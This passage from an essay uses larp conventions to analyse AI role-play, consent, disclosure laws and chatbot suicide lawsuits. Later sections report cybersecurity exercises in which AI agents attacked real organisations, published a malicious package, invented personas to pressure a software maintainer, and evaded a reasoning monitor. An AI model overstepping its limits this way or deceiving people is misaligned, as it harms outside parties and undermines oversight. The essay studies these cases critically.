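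Both companies' documents describe goals. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI saying that its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated guidelines. Anna therefore can't use either document to predict exactly what a chatbot will do with her duchess.

### Whether compliance is consent

The chatbot wrote Anna's speech without objecting, but this is even weaker evidence of agreement than Ben's silence at the feast, because its developer trained it to follow instructions. A reply that began "I'd love to play the duchess" wouldn't be much better evidence. If Anna had the chatbot generate its reply again, it might suggest that she play the duchess herself, and there would be no more reason to treat one reply as its real answer than the other. A transcript can even contain an agreement that the model never generated, since OpenAI lets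 developers who build on its models insert messages under the assistant's name.

It is also unclear why a model's consent would matter. Ben's mattered because he was the one on his knees. If a model has no experiences or interests, Anna can't wrong it with a cruel scene any more than she can wrong her notebook, so she doesn't need its permission. Some philosophers think that future models, or even present ones, might have interests that count morally. If they are right, permission might matter, but compliance from a system trained to comply would be very weak evidence that it was willing. Either way, the model's compliance doesn't support Anna's alibi.

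Models can refuse, and some can end a conversation. In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 this ability in its chat app, for use only in extreme cases, after repeated attempts to redirect an abusive user had failed. The company said it was highly uncertain whether its models had any moral status, and it presented the feature as a precaution with little downside in case they did.

This resembles the Lookdown, which let Ben walk out of a scene without explaining himself. Staying means more when there is a way out, but only if the one who stays could have used it freely. Players of *Gang Rape* stayed partly out of duty to one another. Whether a model stays depends on dispositions the company trained and conditions it set. Anthropic intended the exit for persistent abuse, not for a part the model would rather not play. So if the conversation about the duchess continues to the end,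 Anna can conclude that she didn't trigger the exit, but not that the chatbot was a willing co-player in the sense that Ben was. Leaving is also less of a boundary than it was at the manor, because the user can immediately open a new conversation.

Other people's consent may still matter. If the duchess's speech mocks a stammering baker who is obviously Ben, Anna has used him in a fiction he never joined, as Valle used the women in his photographs. The chatbot's willingness to write the baker can't substitute for Ben's consent.

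### Labels for a machine and for a story

Ben and the duchess's other courtiers could see gowns and goblets. The chatbot has mostly text to go on, so Anna's opening message has to establish the fiction, as the costumes, the manor and the Friday briefing did for the courtiers. Some textual markers do this well, including quotation. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, instructions in quoted text have no authority of their own. If Anna pastes in last year's script, in which the duchess shouts "Burn every letter in this house", the model should treat the line as part of the script, not as an order to delete Anna's correspondence.

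But the opening message can disappear. OpenAI explains that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process in full, the software drops part of the history, and users may not realise it. It gives priority to the newest and most relevant parts, which may well include Anna's announcement. If the announcement is dropped, the model continues from a page of threats without the sentence attributing them to a duchess. The threats have then lost their context, much like those in the screenshot of Carla's dwarf, although here nobody removed it on purpose.

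Companies also label the conversation for the user. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented or famous characters, has displayed a notice that they aren't talking to a real person and should treat everything a character says as fiction. The notice applies equally to a dragon's account of its treasure and a "psychologist's" account of depression. Because such a label never changes, Ben can't use it to tell when the lady's remarks have stopped being part of the story. The label on the fetish site in Valle's case had the same weakness.

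Lawmakers have concentrated on a different misunderstanding, that a chatbot is human. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they aren't communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a clear notice if a reasonable person might otherwise believe that the chatbot is human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also by default remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is an AI and that they should take a break. Both laws require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

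A user learns from these notices who is speaking, but not whether the speaker's words belong to a story. Someone can know that the lady is a program and still believe that the program loves him. For that user, "this is an AI" repeats something he has already accepted. The interruption itself may help him more, because it comes from outside the fiction, in a voice that isn't the lady's, and gives him a chance to notice how long he has been in the story. But three hours is a long time to wait for the California reminder, and a user who comes back for forty minutes every night may never see it.

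California's law exempts some video game characters if they can talk only about the game and can't discuss topics such as mental health or self-harm. A player has few chances to mistake the game for something else when a blacksmith talks only about swords. Anna's chatbot can write the duchess's speech, explain a tax form and comment on Anna's marriage in one conversation, so Anna has to keep track of where the story stops.

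None of these notices is for the people who see the speech later. If Anna's sister finds it in an email with no explanation, knowing that a machine wrote it may even puzzle her more, since she will want to know what Anna typed to get it.

### Novelists also work alone

A novelist can write a murderer's monologue without co-players, without anyone agreeing that it is fiction, and without props such as a throne or banners. If that is acceptable, it may seem unfair to ask more of Anna because she used a chatbot.

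But the novelist signs the book and usually accepts that she wrote the monologue, so she doesn't need an excuse for having written it. If a reader asks why the murderer is so persuasive, she can say that she wanted him to be, and the reader can think this brave or irresponsible. She may add that she doesn't share his opinions. That does deflect an inference, but she is helped by a convention her readers already know, since they chose a book with "a novel" on the cover and understand that novels contain murderers.

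Anna can take the same position. She asked for a cruel speech because she wanted one for a cruel character, and she is happy to tell anyone so. The chatbot's agreement is then as irrelevant as a typewriter's would be. It also doesn't matter that she declared the fiction alone, since she isn't using it to disown anything.

Authorship doesn't make every text acceptable. A novelist who puts a neighbour's medical history into her book has still published it, and changing the neighbour's occupation may not excuse her. Because she owns the work, people can hold her to account for it. Claiming authorship therefore doesn't help someone who declares a story as cover, because that person needs others to believe that the content belongs to a character.

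The comparison with the novelist is less exact when it comes to the writing itself. The novelist chose every sentence, while Anna described a scene and received sentences she hadn't thought of. If one of them is vile, she could say that the machine wrote it, and the company could say that the machine wrote what she asked for. Each would be partly right, but if both excuses were accepted, nobody would count as the sentence's author. Anna can't have intended a line she had never seen, but she is responsible at least for her request and for what she does with the result, since she can delete the line after reading it.

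Suppose Anna keeps it and delivers the speech as the duchess at next year's feast. Ben, this time playing one of the starving townspeople, may think a little better of her because she didn't invent the cruellest line herself, just as he might if the organiser had written it. But she picked that line out of two hundred words and decided to say it to him.

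## When a model's output has effects outside the chat

Anna read the chatbot's speech before Ben heard it, could delete any line, and chose when to say it. Often nobody has this control over a model's output. A stranger may copy the text and use it, the text may hurt the person who asked for it, or the software may act on what it generates by sending a message or running a program. Calling the output a story protects people much less in some of these cases than in others.

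### Text that works whoever speaks it

If Anna asks a model to play a wizard who explains how to make onion soup, Ben can cook from the wizard's speech. The wizard is imaginary, but if the quantities are right, the soup will be as good as one from a cookbook, because a recipe works whether or not anyone means it. An insult, by contrast, hurts Ben mainly because he thinks somebody means it, so it loses much of its force once he knows that only a fictional duchess does.

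The same goes for dangerous instructions and for computer code. In a larp set in a modern office, a bitter technician might leave behind a program that erases the company's files. The prop for this program could be a page of nonsense. But if a model writes a working version, it will erase the files on any computer that runs it, even if the owner knows nothing about the role-play.

Even a good alibi doesn't stop a working program from doing harm. Anna may be a larper who wants a convincing technician, as she says, and her account deflects any suspicion that she wants to erase somebody's files. But another player could post the program online, and someone with no interest in larp could run it. So a company can believe everything Anna tells it and still have a reason to leave out the parts of the program that work.

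A false claim about a real person does most of its damage when someone believes it, so markers of play matter more here. Nobody will think worse of Ben's employer because a town crier announces in rhyme that he sells stolen dragon eggs. But if the chatbot writes a sober news report, using the employer's real name, that a court has convicted him of fraud, people who come across it have no reason to doubt it, because they won't see Anna's opening message about the larp. If customers leave because of the report, the employer loses them whether or not Anna meant it.

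Stories seldom need technical instructions that would work in real life. Thriller readers don't test a chemist's method. They believe in him because he snaps at his assistant and checks the door twice, so a vague or wrong step serves the scene as well as a correct one. But some novelists pride themselves on accuracy, and many technical details are in any library. Whether a model should include a detail therefore also depends on how much harm the detail could do and how much the model would add to what people can easily find.

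### When the story affects the user

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October. Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother's lawsuit over son's suicide* (2026) says she alleged that he died shortly after encouragement from a chatbot imitating Daenerys Targaryen, a *Game of Thrones* character. Dawn reports that she also alleged he had become emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

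These allegations could hold even if Setzer knew the chatbot wasn't a real queen. People can grow attached to a character they know is invented, as larpers know from bleed, when feelings from the game carry over into life outside it. At a larp, the person playing the queen could have stepped out of the part and asked him how he was. A chatbot has no player who might notice that something is wrong, so the company has to provide another way to notice.

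Character.AI argued that the First Amendment gave its users a right to receive what the chatbot generated. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the court let the company assert its users' rights but wasn't prepared to hold that the output was protected speech. The court allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed in May 2025. The National Law Review says the court treated the chatbot as a product, because the claims concerned specific design features, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says it remained an open question whether the chatbot was a product.

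If Garcia had complained only about a character's lines, Character.AI could have defended them as fiction by comparing itself to a novelist's publisher. That defense is harder to make against a complaint about how the company designed and sold a character that converses with a child.

In January 2026, Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed to settle the case before any court had decided whether Garcia's allegations were true. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that they also settled four other cases. They didn't disclose the terms. The court then dismissed the lawsuit, and JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties had 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause.

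In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company is the one that points to a fiction. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they allege ChatGPT became his suicide coach and isolated him from the people he loved. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, and that OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged his messages while the company did nothing.

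OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. In its answer to the court, summarised in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said that the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use and got past the warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as that he was "building a character".

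Players usually say "it was my character" to explain their own conduct, but OpenAI is using a user's claim about a character to explain why its product kept answering. The claim might explain a single answer, since one question from a novelist about a suicidal character is no cause for alarm. But Adam's parents allege that he had also told the chatbot about his own suicidal thoughts and attempts. After such disclosures, the mention of a character is a poor reason to treat the next question as research, just as Ben's signature on the list was a poor reason for Anna to carry on once he had gone pale. OpenAI's argument would be even weaker if the chatbot suggested a fictional purpose first.

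If a teenager in distress hid his state of mind behind a character, he misled the company about himself, but he didn't consent to being harmed by it. The hundred referrals are evidence that OpenAI had safeguards and that these often worked as designed. They are also evidence that the software repeatedly detected signs of danger, which makes it harder for the company to say that a story deceived it.

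Outsiders can't fully check how much of this is true because they haven't been able to read the whole chat history. OpenAI gave the transcripts to the court under seal. In December, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the family had chosen to keep only selected parts sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision about what to make public.

The case is still going on. In the San Francisco County Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a judge grouped it with eleven others on 3 February and paused all twelve until a trial judge could take them over. The order didn't address whether OpenAI was liable. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports three more cases in October. One alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew 15-year-old Mathias Habib into conversations that persuaded him death was freedom. As reported, that complaint involves no role-play, so a company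 could handle declared fictions perfectly and still face similar lawsuits.

In another of the twelve cases, one of the victims wasn't a party to the chat. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Both estates are suing OpenAI, and the complaints allege that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including a belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's lawsuit continue alongside hers. The judge noted that a chatbot might encourage harm to others without encouraging self-harm in the same way, so an answer in one case might not settle the other. Even if OpenAI could show that Soelberg had accepted some risk by using ChatGPT, that argument wouldn't apply to his mother.

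### Break-ins during an exercise

Developers also build agents by connecting models to software that carries out the commands the models generate. Companies use capture-the-flag exercises to test how well agents can hack. The agent has to break into a computer and find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The target is supposed to be a made-up company on a sealed network, and everyone responsible for it has agreed to the attack. The exercise is close to a game with a shared frame and consenting players.

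Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity exercises. Each model's instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that had built the exercises. Anthropic found the break-ins by reviewing 141,006 past runs, and the two organisations it had reached hadn't noticed anything.

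The made-up target in one exercise had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database of customer or business records. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package in the public library from which most programmers install Python packages. Fifteen real systems ran it during the hour or so before the library removed it, and the model used a password it obtained this way to enter a security firm's database. The package was part of an imaginary contest, but it worked on those fifteen systems exactly as a criminal's would have. The third model, an unreleased research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

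In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. It called this belief arguably reasonable, since such exercises often include realistic details. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation, writing that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had said. By then it had also found a fourth case, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, this case dated from January but wasn't discovered until August.

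### Did they take the targets for part of the game?

The answer differs from model to model. In the reasoning it wrote between actions, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed the company was a permitted target because the names matched and it could reach the company from the exercise. This is more like a player who knows that the house next door is real and thinks the neighbours have joined the game. When Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

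The research model spent a long time testing whether its internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete copy. Late in the run, it realized that the system it had entered was real and stopped. In July, Anthropic took some comfort from this. But in most of the researchers' replays of the run, the model kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Mythos 5 is the hardest to excuse. Early in its run, it wrote that if this were the real internet, publishing the package would be an actual attack and "NOT okay". In the same passage of reasoning, it concluded that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. The researchers showed each piece of evidence by itself to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real only three times, in about 1 per cent of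 its actions. It described what it found as part of the simulation in 72 per cent and didn't address the question in the other 27 per cent.

The researchers also tested whether the stated belief explained the attack. They restarted the model shortly before it committed to publishing the package and gave it stronger signs that the internet was real. With these signs, the model acknowledged in its reasoning that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent. Yet it acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of replays either way. If a mistaken belief had been the main reason for the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

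The belief still affected what the model did. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder to leave everything outside the task alone stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because of what it had already done.

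This resembles the case of Dev and the potion, where Dev's friends asked whether the thief's greed really explained the theft, given everything else the thief could have done. Anthropic could test the same question by running the scene again with one fact changed. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was aware of misleading anyone, but a model can give a bad explanation without lying.

These are still Anthropic's findings about its own products. Replayed scenes can't perfectly reproduce the originals, and the company relied heavily on other language models to sort the results. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate all four cases.

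### The maintainer who said no

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in its own exercises on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see what the models could do.

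In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a free software project that real people use. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, the volunteer who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the attempts had caused real harm, but thought the outcome had sometimes depended on somebody being alert.

AISI says it can't yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test. The technical paper, quoted at length by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), expresses the same uncertainty about whether the model recognised real people as real. According to Digital Health Insights, the agent repeatedly considered whether its surroundings were real and at one point concluded that it was probably on the real internet, but carried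 on. AISI had only a summary of the agent's reasoning, so its evidence is weaker than Anthropic's for Mythos 5.

The deception doesn't settle the question either. According to the paper, the agent planned to delay a comment from one invented reviewer so that it would look independent. That might suggest the agent knew there was a person to fool, but an agent in a simulated exercise might plan the same thing to fool a simulated maintainer, just as the duchess can plot against a courtier without Anna having anything against his player.

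### Why a sincere mistake is not an alibi

Suppose a player at Anna's feast climbs through a farmhouse window and takes a bundle of letters. He sincerely thinks the farm is part of the game, because the organiser said on Friday that every building on the estate was. The farmer has never heard of the larp.

The farmer, whose window is broken, may come to accept that the player is no thief. He would then be accepting an excuse, in Scott and Lyman's sense, because the player admits the break-in and pleads that he didn't know. With an alibi of play, the player would instead claim that the act wasn't really a break-in, only a knight's raid on an enemy camp. He can offer that alibi only to the other players, because they had agreed to treat such raids as the knight's acts and the farmer hadn't.

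An excuse, unlike an alibi, leaves room for further questions. The farmer can ask why the player didn't stop when he saw a child's school bag in the hall. He may forgive a man who turned round at once but not one who decided that the bag was an unusually realistic prop. The security firm whose database Mythos 5 entered is in the farmer's position, and so is the maintainer in AISI's case. They never joined a game, so they have no obligation to interpret the intrusion charitably, and they may want to know more than whether the intruder was honestly mistaken.

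Learning that harm was a mistake is also less reassuring when a model made it than when a person did. The player will probably remember the farmhouse for the rest of his life, but a company can run thousands of copies of a model, and any of them may make the same mistake tomorrow. In Anthropic's later simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent. The newer models always stated first that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, which makes the result hard to interpret, but it doesn't show that they would have been careful if they had been wrong.

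The excuse can also mislead the people or software meant to check it. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning to look for reckless behaviour. It would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it took the model's reasoning as evidence that nothing real was at stake. A group that always accepts "it's what my character would do" makes the same error, but its members can at least see that Carla is upset.

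### Who answers for it

A character that a model plays can't be held responsible for harm, so people argue about how to divide responsibility between the user who asked, the company that developed the model, and whoever deployed it by connecting it to an app or a set of tools and letting people use it.

In the petition to group the ChatGPT cases, the families' lawyers blame OpenAI's design choices, such as a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms and a habit of agreeing with the user. On this view, a user who came to rely on a character was doing what the design encouraged. OpenAI puts much more weight on what the user did, as in its argument about Adam Raine's character. It has also called ChatGPT a "software based service", and American product liability law traditionally covers products, not services.

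Defendants can also use older arguments that they owed no duty or did not cause the injury. Mondaq cites a case against the gambling company DraftKings in which a federal court dismissed addiction claims because New York law requires a physical injury for this kind of claim. A user left heartbroken by a chatbot might therefore have a real grievance but no product liability case in New York.

There was no ordinary user to blame for the break-ins. Anthropic had developed the models and was running the tests. Irregular had built the exercises, but Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes as though it alone were responsible. AISI admits that its choices enabled the behaviour to some degree. Willison thinks the attacks were entirely unsurprising given open internet access and no filters. That is fair about the risk of some attack, but it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19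 actions in only 43 of the 122 runs. The difference between the models probably has more to do with how their developers trained them than with AISI's set-up.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler thinks investigators could judge what was foreseeable, and how well people supervised an agent, differently depending on whether the agent understood it was acting on real systems. But the firm adds that this wouldn't by itself settle any legal question about intent. That seems right, since a court would still need a person or company whose intent or carelessness it could judge.

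Responsibility is best judged by what each party knew and could have changed. When the chatbot texts Ben's resignation to his real employer during a role-play scene at court, Anna is responsible for having connected it to Ben's phone without asking him. The company that made the app could have had it show every message to a person before sending it. The developer could have trained the model to check whether a phone is a prop. Any one of these precautions would have saved Ben's job, so none of the three is excused by the others' failures. If Anna had lied to the app about whose phone it was, she would be more responsible, but the app would still have sent a resignation without asking anybody.

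### What refusing dark fiction would cost

Companies that fear lawsuits may have their chatbots refuse all dark stories, and writers and players have good reason to object. The duchess's speech to her starving town contains nothing anyone could use against a real person. Refusing to write it makes no one safer and leaves Anna with a blandly apologetic duchess. Dark fiction can also be valuable, and most of the players Montola interviewed thought their harrowing games were worthwhile. Someone who has lived through abuse may want to write the abuser's lines because she has heard them.

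The people who lose out when a chatbot refuses are also easy to overlook. Harm caused by a chatbot may lead to a lawsuit and a newspaper report, but nobody hears about the novelist who closes the window after it turns her away. The complaints and incident reports don't measure how many writers a stricter rule would turn away or how many people it would protect, so any claim about which number is larger is a guess.

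Refusing to write a novelist's scene risks less harm than giving a teenager an answer he should never have had, because the novelist can write the scene herself, while the teenager may not be able to undo what follows. This is a strong reason to refuse particular content, but a weak reason to refuse dark themes. A chatbot can write about a father standing in his dead son's bedroom without describing how the son died, and it can show a chemist's temper without including the working steps of his chemistry.

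The hard cases are those in which the user may be at risk. A novelist writing about a suicidal boy may send the same first message as a suicidal boy who says he is writing a novel. Refusing both would fail the novelist and might leave the boy alone. The chatbot could instead pause the story when a user has also said worrying things about himself, and ask plainly how he is. Asking once would only briefly interrupt and mildly annoy a novelist who is well, but a writer who has to prove every evening that she is well will soon go elsewhere, perhaps to a chatbot that never asks.

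A ban on dark fiction would also not have prevented the break-ins, because nobody had asked those agents to play a cruel character. They were doing a hacking exercise with a live connection, and checking that connection could have prevented much of the damage.
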